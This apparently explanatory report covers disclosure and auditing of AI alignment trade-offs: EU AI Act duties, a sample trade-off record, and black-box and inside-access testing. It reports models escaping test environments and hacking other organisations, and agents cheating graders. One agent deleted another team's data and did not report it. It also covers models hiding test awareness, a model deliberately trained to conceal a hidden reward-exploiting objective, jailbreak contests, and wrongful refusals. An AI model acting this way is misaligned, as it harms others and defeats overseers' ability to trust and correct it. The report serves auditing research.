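Most of the models in earlier sections fall under the rules for general-purpose models, which are already in force. *Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what their makers have to document, including the key design choices and their "rationale", what training is meant to optimise, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power used. Makers of models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most powerful models, must also describe their evaluation results, adversarial testing and alignment. Makers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

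The wording on design choices is almost the same in both annexes, but Annex XI has no clause on trade-offs. A thorough developer might explain its trade-offs under "rationale" anyway. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A rejected checkpoint therefore seems to need no documentation of its own, and would appear in the file only if the developer mentioned it when explaining the released model.

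### Two hundred words for the reasons

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply, includes a form with one field for the design of the training process and another for "how and why key design choices were made". The recommended lengths are 400 words for the first field and 200 for the second. The sample answer for the first field mentions ten passes over a dataset of human preferences to align the model with "human values", but doesn't specify whose preferences they were.

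The field's 200 words have to cover all the key choices in training. For a large model, these could include the mix of data, the weight on each reward, the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the choice of checkpoint. Two hundred words could cover one trade-off reasonably well, but a developer that split them equally among these four choices would have 50 words to explain why it rejected a version that served more people.

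The public doesn't see the answers, although the code encourages companies to consider publishing them. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sees them only if it asks. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only what the Office strictly needs at the time. National regulators have to go through the Office, and everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential.

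Companies that build products on the model don't automatically get the rationale either. From December 2027, a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model will have to document its own trade-offs without knowing which ones came with the model. It can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's limitations, and should normally get it within 14 days, but the code allows the model's provider to protect trade secrets.

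### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, get access to the models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to a spokesman quoted by Cornelißen in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

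The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, Global Relay reports in *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

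The Office later sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission has since asked how many incidents there were and how the companies changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

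On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). There is no public sign that the Office has yet fined a company or ordered changes to a model under these powers.

The reported questions also don't cover whose preferences the models learned from, or which versions the companies rejected. The Office could ask about these, because the form has a field for the rationale. But it has limited staff, and incidents in which a model hacks another company will come first. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published before the powers took effect, reports that 40 staff work on AI safety. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most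 demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

### The fields of a trade-off record

A trade-off record is a developer's written account of how it decided between options that serve competing alignment goals. It needs eight fields: the options considered, their scores, the people consulted, the option chosen, the reason for the choice, the approver, the dates and what would lead the developer to reopen the decision.

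The options listed should include any that the developer ruled out before training. The record should also give the total number of versions tried and include the version that scored best on each measure, which makes it harder for a developer to list only weak alternatives.

The scores have to come from the same tests, with the same system prompt and filters, or the reader can't compare them. Even then, they can look more precise than they are. In the earlier example with three training runs, 4% of attacks on run A succeeded and 5% of those on run C. With 2,000 attacks on each, that is 80 successes for run A and 100 for run C. If the two runs were equally robust, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The record should therefore give the size of each test and flag any differences that could be due to chance. It should also mark anything the developer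 didn't measure as "not measured", which is more useful than a guess.

Sahoo and colleagues want the communities affected by a trade-off to take part in the decision. A list of the people consulted can make it look as if they agreed, so the record should also include what they preferred.

The reason for a choice is the easiest field to fake. A team that picked run A because it was cheap could look at the scores afterwards and write that it had cared most about resisting attacks, and the scores would fit either explanation. To prevent this, the team can write down its rule for choosing before it sees any scores, as medical researchers do when they register what they will measure before a trial begins.

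A company could still backdate the rule, although a cryptographic seal can show that a document existed by a certain date. The EU code offers some protection against later changes by having signatories keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after the model's release. They must also protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", but that wording may not cover deliberate changes.

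The record should name the person who approved the trade-off, so that auditors know whom to question. Annex IV already requires signatures on test reports, and signing the decision based on them would take little extra effort. If another senior person disagreed, the record should include the disagreement.

The last field lists the conditions under which the developer would reconsider the trade-off. If Anthropic had published in advance the false-alarm rate at which it would loosen Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, outsiders would have better understood why it loosened them two months after launch.

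### A completed record

Here is an invented record for runs A, B and C. The runs are pilots on a small model, and the costs are estimates for the full-size one. If the developer had already trained all three at full size, the money for B would already be spent, so its cost would no longer be a reason to reject it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options considered | A: annotators from 10 countries and extensive attack training. B: annotators from 40 countries and less attack training. C: like A, but with older safety examples. D: B's annotators and A's attack training. We did not pilot D because we estimated its full cost at $3.4 million, and the limit was $3 million. We piloted nine versions. None of the other six had the best score on any measure. |
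| Scores | Group gap: A 18 points, B 9, C 19. Attack success: A 4%, B 7%, C 5%. Wrongful refusals: A 3%, B 3%, C 4%. Cost: A $1.0 million, B $2.5 million, C $1.2 million. We surveyed 500 people in each of 20 language groups and used 2,000 attacks and 2,000 harmless requests. Yoruba speakers were the least satisfied group each time (A 72%, B 80%, C 71%). |
| People consulted | The security team, regional staff, and 60 users from the five least satisfied groups. Of the users, 41 preferred B. |
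| Choice | A |
| Reason | Our rule was to allow no more than 5% attack success, the current model's rate, and then take the smallest group gap. B failed the attack limit. A's gap was smaller than C's, but the difference could be luck. A was also cheaper. |
| Approved by | Head of model releases. The head of international products disagreed. |
| Dates | Rule and options: 2 March. Scores: 18 May. Choice: 21 May. |
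| What would reopen it | The full-size model exceeds 5% attack success or satisfies less than 70% of any group, or the estimated cost of D falls below $3 million. Otherwise, we will review the choice on 1 December. |

The record shows who is worse off because the team chose A. The share of Yoruba speakers satisfied with the model is 8 percentage points lower than it would have been under B, and most of the users consulted wanted B. The record also shows that the same rule would have selected B if the team had set the limit at 7% instead of 5%. A critic who thinks 5% was too strict can argue about that number instead of guessing at the company's motives.

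Option D matters most if the developer claims that it had no choice. Sahoo and colleagues warn that developers may misuse their impossibility result by claiming that the limits of computation excuse biased systems. The developer can truthfully say that none of its pilots combined B's group gap with A's resistance to attack, but not that the combination is impossible, because it never piloted D, the obvious way to try for it. The record shows that the developer stopped at a budget limit, which it could have raised.

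Listing more options won't always help, because a developer can't pilot everything and critics can always name another version it might have tried. The fair test is whether the developer tried the obvious options, given the resources they required and how badly some people fared under the option it chose.

### Who should read which fields

Companies will object that a full record gives away trade secrets and helps attackers. Both are good reasons to restrict some of the details, but they don't apply equally to every field. One possible division is this:

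| Field | Public | Auditors, in confidence | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options considered | A sentence on each, and the number of versions tried | Training settings, data mixes and saved versions | Public version automatically, the rest on request |
| Scores | Results by group, wrongful refusals, overall attack success and share of budget | Individual answers, successful attacks and exact costs | Public version automatically, the rest on request |
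| People consulted | The groups and what they preferred | Minutes and survey data | Minutes on request |
| Choice and reason | In full, except for details that would help attackers | In full | In full, automatically |
| Approved by | Job titles | Names | Names, automatically |
| Dates | In full | Every earlier draft | In full, with drafts on request |
| What would reopen it | In full, except for details that would help attackers | In full | In full, automatically |

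Regulators should receive part of the record without having to ask. Under the EU code, the AI Office has to explain why it needs each item, which is hard if it doesn't know that a better-performing version existed. With a short list of rejected options, the office would know what to ask about.

The trade-secret objection is strongest for training settings and data mixes, which a competitor could copy. It is much weaker for results, because a rival that learned B's group gap was 9 points would know such a model was possible but not how to build it. Exact budgets could reveal a company's plans, so the public version gives only the share spent on each goal, which still shows whether a company spent 2% or 40% of its alignment budget on reaching more kinds of people.

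The overall success rate is of little use to attackers, but a list of the prompts that worked would help them a lot. The list of attacks the developer tested is also sensitive, because if a company followed Sahoo and colleagues' suggestion and defended against 100 realistic scenarios, publishing them all would show attackers which methods it hadn't considered. The public could see broad categories, such as role-play or requests split into harmless-looking pieces, while auditors saw the full list and judged whether it left out anything important.

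Some details will be hard to classify, such as a finding that a model resists attacks in English but not in Yoruba. Yoruba speakers have good reason to want to know this, but publishing it would also help people trying to get around the safeguards. The developer could give auditors the figures at once and publish them after a fixed period, say 90 days, whether or not it had fixed the problem. Security researchers often set deadlines like this when they report software flaws, because a company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has less reason to fix it.

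Another objection is that compulsory disclosure often informs no one. Chae and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that nutrition labels and privacy notices impose costs and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, but still recommend limiting the detail. Trade-off records should be limited too, because training a large model involves hundreds of small decisions, and recording them all would make the important ones hard to find. A developer could write a record only when the options differed by more than chance on a published measure, or when the decision committed more than, say, 5% of the alignment budget.

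A company's lawyers may also worry that a signed document showing the company knew B served Yoruba speakers better could help somebody sue it. As long as records are voluntary, a company that keeps careful ones takes on a risk that a company with no records avoids. A legal duty to keep them would remove most of that difference, and the EU could start by adding a field for rejected options to its existing form.

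## Checking a disclosure by testing the released model

Anyone who can use a model can check some of what its developer has published about it. Black-box access (sending the model inputs and reading its outputs) is enough to check a refusal rate. It also lets outsiders study which values the model puts first and whose opinions it repeats, although these tests can't show how the model came to be that way.

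### Checking a refusal rate

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused 0.40% of harmless requests when it had no system prompt. To check this, an outsider has to use the same model version through the API, with no system prompt and in the same seven languages. The tester writes harmless requests on sensitive subjects, sends them to the model, and has a person or another model decide which answers are refusals. The tester then compares the share of refusals with 0.40%, allowing for random variation.

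Luck matters a great deal because refusals are so rare. In 250 requests, the tester should expect one refusal if the claim is true and two if the real rate is twice as high, and nobody could tell those apart. The number of requests needed is roughly

n = [ 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the claimed rate and p₁ is the true rate the tester wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of rejecting a true claim to 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance that it rejects the claim when the true rate is p₁.

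| Claimed rate | True rate | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | about 320 |
| 0.4% | 0.8% | about 2,500 |
| 0.4% | 0.6% | about 8,900 |
| 0.4% | 0.5% | about 33,500 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many requests are needed when the counts are this small. With 2,500 requests, the tester expects 10 refusals if the claim is true and 20 if the real rate is 0.8%. An exact test would reject the claim at 18 or more refusals, and would detect the higher rate only about 70% of the time. Getting back to 80% takes nearly 3,000 requests.

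Sending the same request many times is a poor substitute for writing new ones. If a tester sends m requests k times each, and answers to the same request have a correlation of ρ, the results are worth about as much as answers to mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) separate requests. With 250 requests, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,500 answers are worth about as much as single answers to 455 separate requests.

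At Fable 5.2's prices, running 2,500 requests of 100 tokens each, with 500-token answers, would cost about $52. Writing 2,500 different requests in seven languages would cost far more.

Grading errors can easily make an accurate claim look wrong. Suppose an automated grader catches 95% of real refusals but also labels 0.5% of ordinary answers as refusals. If the true rate is 0.4%, the measured rate will be about 0.88%, roughly double. A person can easily correct the false positives by reading all of the flagged answers, since there will be only about 22. The missed refusals are harder to find because they are scattered among the other 2,478 answers.

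Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced both errors when it measured how often models cheat on its tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI revised an automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its published rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

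### When the numbers don't match

Suppose the tester finds 25 refusals in 2,500 requests, or 1%. A gap that large is almost certainly not due to chance, but it might come from the choice of requests. Meta's Llama 2, for example, refused a far higher share of prompts that only looked dangerous than of ordinary prompts. A tester who writes more borderline requests than Anthropic did will get a higher refusal rate from the same model, even if Anthropic reported its own result correctly.

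People also disagree about which requests are harmless. A tester might count a refusal to discuss doses of an illegal drug as wrongful, while Anthropic marked Sonnet 5 down for giving specific doses.

A claim that compares two released models is less sensitive to these choices, because the tester can send both models the same requests. Anthropic reported that wrongful refusals rose from 0.40% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.59% for Sonnet 5. At those rates, a tester would need about 21,000 requests per model to confirm the increase. With borderline requests, on which the models refused, say, 8% and 12%, about 880 per model would be enough. The tester would then know which model refuses more borderline requests, but little about how often either refuses ordinary users.

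Testers should also report every claim they checked. Someone who tests 20 true claims, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent falsehood.

### Making models choose between values

To test how a model weighs competing goals, researchers write requests that it can't answer without favouring one value over another. A refusal test can't show much about this.

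Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 410,000 such requests. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models then wrote requests that set the values in each pair against each other, including versions in which the user already favored one of the values. One user, about to address a company's board, wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. A model can't fully do this task as asked and also protect the business from a bad decision.

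Zhang and colleagues put the requests to 12 models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (answers that strongly oppose a value) to 6 (answers that strongly favour it), and an automated grader placed each model's answer on the scale. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each of the two values and used the larger figure as their measure of disagreement. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which would result if, for example, six models scored 5 and the other six scored 2.

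At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of 300,000 distinct requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Claude models put more emphasis on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok on efficiency. Emphasis on some other values, such as social equity, did not divide as clearly by company.

These patterns describe how the models differ from each other, so they don't show that Gemini would put emotional depth ahead of accuracy. They also don't explain why a model has its priorities. OpenAI may have decided to favour efficiency, or its annotators may have liked short answers. Claude models wrote about two-thirds of the requests, and Claude 4 Opus identified the values that each model expressed. Several of the researchers also worked at Anthropic or were on its fellowship programme, so a rival company could reasonably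 ask for the test to be repeated with other graders.

The part of the study that checks a published promise may be more useful to an auditor. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether five OpenAI models had followed it. By majority vote, all five failed to follow the Spec on 0.7% of the requests where they largely agreed and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Some of these failures were unavoidable. Under the Spec, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with harm, so when a question could serve either research or an attack, any answer might break one of the rules.

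The judges often disagreed, too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%, so changing the judge could move the result by nearly 13 percentage points. The researchers' own reading is also open to dispute. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach because the Spec asks models to present views from across the spectrum, but many readers would think the models were right to refuse.

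Researchers can also take the conflicts from psychology instead of from a model's conversations. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic human values in a circle, with opposing values such as power and universalism on opposite sides. This yields 12 conflicting pairs, chosen without using any company's model. The paper justifies applying the theory to models partly by citing its validation in 82 countries. But that research studied people, and a model's values may not follow the same pattern.

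With enough forced choices, a tester can score a model's values the way a reward model scores answers. If a model favours honesty over tact in 70% of conflicts, honesty's score is 0.847 higher, like answer A's in the 70/30 example. But the ranking depends on which conflicts are in the test. Tact will score higher if most of them involve a grieving relative than if most involve a safety inspection.

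### Whose opinions a model reflects

Outsiders can use existing opinion surveys to compare a model with the public. OpinionQA, a test from 2023, compared language models' answers to US poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatches were large and remained even when the researchers told a model which group to answer for. Newer studies compare models with people in many more countries.

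*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared ten models with survey respondents across Europe. For each question, it divides the distance between a person's answer and the model's by the length of the scale and subtracts the result from 1. If a person answers 8 and a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The models' average scores over people and questions ranged from 0.581 to 0.745.

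A score of 0.7 may be less impressive than it sounds, because a model can score fairly well without reflecting anybody's views. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answered 5 would score about 0.73, and one that answered at random would score about 0.64. These aren't the right baselines for the European surveys, where answers aren't spread evenly. The study also calculates how far each group's score is above or below the model's overall score, then averages this over the ten models. This average is more useful to an auditor because it can reveal a group that the models consistently match less well than the rest.

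The way a tester collects the model's answers also affects the results. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the model's most likely answer, makes a model that gives answer A 70% of the time look as if it always gives A. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that greedy decoding misestimates both the average match with people and the spread of answers. A tester can avoid this by sampling many answers to each question. Measuring a 30% minority share to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 900 answers.

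Some tests check whether a model adapts when it learns where a user is from. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) has models answer a survey as a schoolteacher, changes only the country in the prompt, and averages ten runs for each model and country. A close match with real teachers would show that the model can imitate their views when told to, but not that a teacher who just opens the app gets answers that suit her.

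Mentioning the country doesn't always help. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked medical professionals whether a model should give the same answer in every language or adapt to local circumstances. In the United States, 57% chose adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Models told to answer as people from these countries favoured consistency for all three. The language of the prompt had some effect, but in the wrong direction, since German prompts moved the models towards adaptation.

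A person may share few of a model's survey answers and still find it helpful, so it's better to ask people about the model's answers directly. Two public datasets contain this kind of feedback. PRISM (2024) records how about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated their conversations with 21 models, along with details about each person. Community Alignment (2025) contains nearly 200,000 comparisons of model answers by annotators in five countries. A tester could use these datasets to find requests on which groups disagree, but both cover models that are now old, so the tester would still have to pay people to rate a current model's answers.

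### Gray Swan's comparison of companies

If a tester runs the same test on every company's models, a difference between them can't come from the companies having used different tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in early December 2026, takes this approach. It has reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks, though not every model has taken every test. These are some of the results for three models released in November:

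| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The cheating test gives agents ordinary tasks and checks whether they fool the scoring system or overstep their limits. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*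 (2026).

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others would score 8%, and so would a model that cheated 8% of the time in all 25. A customer who needed an agent to manage shared files would want to know which kind of model it was. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, however, is too large to come from two or three unusual scenarios.

Gray Swan also holds public contests in which people attack models without knowing which model they are attacking. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 of the attackers succeeded against any model, so the overall rate depends as much on who took part as on the models, and the ranking should be more reliable than the rates.

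GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Gemini 4 Neon in all three columns of the table, so these figures show no trade-off between the properties they measure. But the weapons tests don't count wrongful refusals. Anyone using the tracker to judge a trade-off would also need to know how often each model refuses harmless requests about chemistry and biology, and how much each model costs to run.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents other people from checking them. Because the choice of questions greatly affects the results, readers have to trust Gray Swan a good deal.

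### What outsiders can't learn from answers alone

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that querying a model and reading its answers is too weak a basis for a serious audit. A model can receive so many inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a failure that only an unusual prompt would trigger. A finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists but, without further assumptions, can't prove that there are none. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

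Auditors can't rely on the model's own account of its reasons. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. So if a model says it refused a request because Anthropic values safety over helpfulness, an auditor learns almost nothing about what Anthropic decided.

Black-box testers also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from the filters around it. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, including a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan. Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that Anthropic had trained Opus to be more cautious. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic had placed around Opus. The cause matters because a developer can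 loosen a filter without retraining the model.

The model being tested may differ from the one described in the system card. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies by an AI safety nonprofit, reports that the final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the version Anthropic released. This shows that the two matched at launch, but not that they still match. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards two months after release, so testers who sent the same questions in June and September could have reached very different conclusions, both correct. Testers should therefore date their results and periodically rerun a fixed set of prompts.

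A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, Forkast reports. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might just show its awareness less. Forkast concludes that the model has learned to hide its awareness, because at the same level of reasoning effort it thought more often than its predecessor about how it would be graded. That is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything.

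Test detection could make a measured rate of misbehaviour much lower than the real one. A model that misbehaves in 5% of real situations, but never when it detects a test, would have a measured rate of 4.2% if it detected 16% of the tests and about 2.9% if it detected 43%. This is probably a smaller problem for wrongful refusals, because a harmless question from a tester looks much like one from anyone else.

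OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses models' awareness of tests and describes the adversarial auditing and the monitoring during training and use that OpenAI does alongside fixed tests. Outsiders can write fixed tests and attempt some adversarial auditing, but they need the company's help to monitor training or other people's conversations.

Black-box testing still has defenders. While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more carefully that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs. Auditors can query a system repeatedly and use the same methods whatever is inside it, and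 the company takes on less risk than if it handed over the weights.

The two papers are compatible, since a minimum requirement can be necessary without being enough. But the later paper's claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice is too strong, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, or a filter may change after testing.

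Outsiders can't query a version that the developer didn't release. In the invented record with runs A, B and C, an outsider could check A's scores but would have to take the developer's word for B's, which show what Yoruba speakers lost. The nearest substitute is another released model. Anyone can send the same requests to Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, confirm that Opus does better on both malicious and permitted ones, and ask Anthropic why Sonnet doesn't. But they can't check whether Anthropic turned down a better version of Sonnet 5, because any evidence of that would be on Anthropic's own servers.

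## Checking a disclosure with access inside the company

Unlike an outsider, an auditor with inside access can examine the model versions the company rejected, the records of who supplied the training data, and what staff wrote while deciding. How much this reveals depends on which of these the company hands over and whether the auditor may disclose the findings.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

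In the invented record with runs A, B and C, the developer said it rejected run B, which served more people than A but was easier to attack. If the developer kept B's weights, an auditor can repeat both tests by sending A and B the same new attacks, with the same system prompt and filters, and asking people in each language group to rate both models' answers. The weights can stay on the company's servers because the raters need only the answers.

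Internal test results help auditors catch selective reporting. Suppose a developer tests ten snapshots with 200 attacks each, and every snapshot would let through 5% of attacks in the long run. By chance, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 2.8%. If the developer releases that snapshot and publishes only its score, the result is real but misleading, which would be obvious to an auditor who could see the other nine scores.

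A company could leave some versions out of the list it gives the auditor. Training uses a lot of computing power, so the auditor can compare the list with the logs of the company's clusters. If the list mentions nine pilot runs and the logs show eleven runs of that size, the auditor should ask about the other two, which may have crashed.

To check a process claim, such as "annotators came from 40 countries", the auditor can pick comparisons at random and trace each one to a worker, a contract and a payment. If the auditor traces 300 comparisons and finds no false records, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false. They should also start from the payments and look for the matching data, because a sample drawn from the company's dataset can't include work that the company paid for and then discarded.

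A developer's claim that it collected comparisons from 40 countries can be true and still give the wrong impression. If it collected 40,000 comparisons and 95% came from one country, the other 39 would have averaged about 51 each. Genuine records show only that the company collected the data. To find out whether the company trained on the comparisons, and how heavily it weighted them, the auditor also needs the training code and settings.

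Reasons are harder to check. The developer in the example said that B exceeded a 5% limit on attack success, so the auditor would look for a dated message or document that set the limit before anyone saw the scores. The auditor would then separately interview the person who approved the decision and the person who disagreed. If both describe a debate about B's extra $1.5 million and neither remembers the attack limit, the written reason is probably not the real one.

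Staff who know that auditors will read their messages can settle awkward matters by phone, and people tend to remember their own part in a decision as better than it was. Still, documents from the time are much harder to sanitize than later explanations. For example, notes that testers made when they had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would be better evidence of what the company knew than the account it published afterwards.

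### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort the access that companies give outside testers into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They wrote the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, but it's easy to see which evidence about a trade-off each level would include.

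| Evidence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved versions of the model | Samples from checkpoints and from a version without harmlessness training | Same, plus the ability to train the model further | Same, plus full access to its internal activity |
| Internal test results | The company's assertions about them | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
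| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Same | Detailed contents and how the company selected them, including the contractors who supplied human data |
| Filters | How they work and perform | Their responses to each prompt | Direct access, including thresholds |
| Messages, minutes and interviews | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The lowest level includes checkpoints, by which Charnock and colleagues mean versions from various points during training. A rejected version that someone wants to test may not be among them. For example, a rival candidate trained on a different pool of annotators isn't an earlier point in the released model's training, so a company could provide every checkpoint on the list without mentioning that candidate.

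Level 2 includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or fragment. With these, some tests of representativeness would need far fewer queries. For example, when the model answers a survey question with a single letter, one query shows how often it would choose each letter, which would otherwise take hundreds of samples to measure.

The annotation records that would settle a process claim appear only at level 3. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had disclosed more about its training data than level 1 requires, and no outside evaluators who had tried full access to a closed model's internals. They thought companies could already provide level 2.

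Auditors can do only as much with this access as their time allows. All three levels include at least 20 business days, the period that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. An auditor with a week to read ten thousand pages of internal reports will mostly read summaries that the company wrote.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

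The first level matches best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon, but consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Their list of what auditors should see is better suited to checking trade-offs than the three access levels, because it includes training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

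A high level of access does not guarantee a high level of assurance. An auditor with complete access to run B's weights could still provide only weak assurance about the choice if the company alone decided to hand over B.

### Four teams look for a planted objective

In the best-known test of whether inside access helps auditors, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked teams who didn't know what it was to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

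The objective was to get high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their mistakes. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring any recipe higher if it contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general objective, not just the specific behaviors it was trained on. Finally, they trained it to avoid revealing the objective when questioned.

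Four teams had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts through an API, did not. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret.

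With only four teams, this is suggestive at best. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with the API. The three successful teams also had the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The data may have given them an unusual advantage, because it included documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. A real company's data would be unlikely to include such documents.

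Marks and colleagues also found a method that didn't require looking inside the model. When they had it write the user's side of the conversation, it revealed information about the biases, because it had been trained to keep them secret only when writing as the assistant. Ordinary chat products don't let people do this, but a company could easily allow it for an auditor.

Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In 2025, Anthropic reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that a single agent found the cause of the same model's behaviour in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

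*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The auditing agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools for inspecting the model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well alone didn't help the agent much. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour, which is another reason to think the original experiment was relatively easy.

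These results weaken the case that auditors always need a model's weights. But the information an auditor needs about a trade-off often isn't in the released model.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

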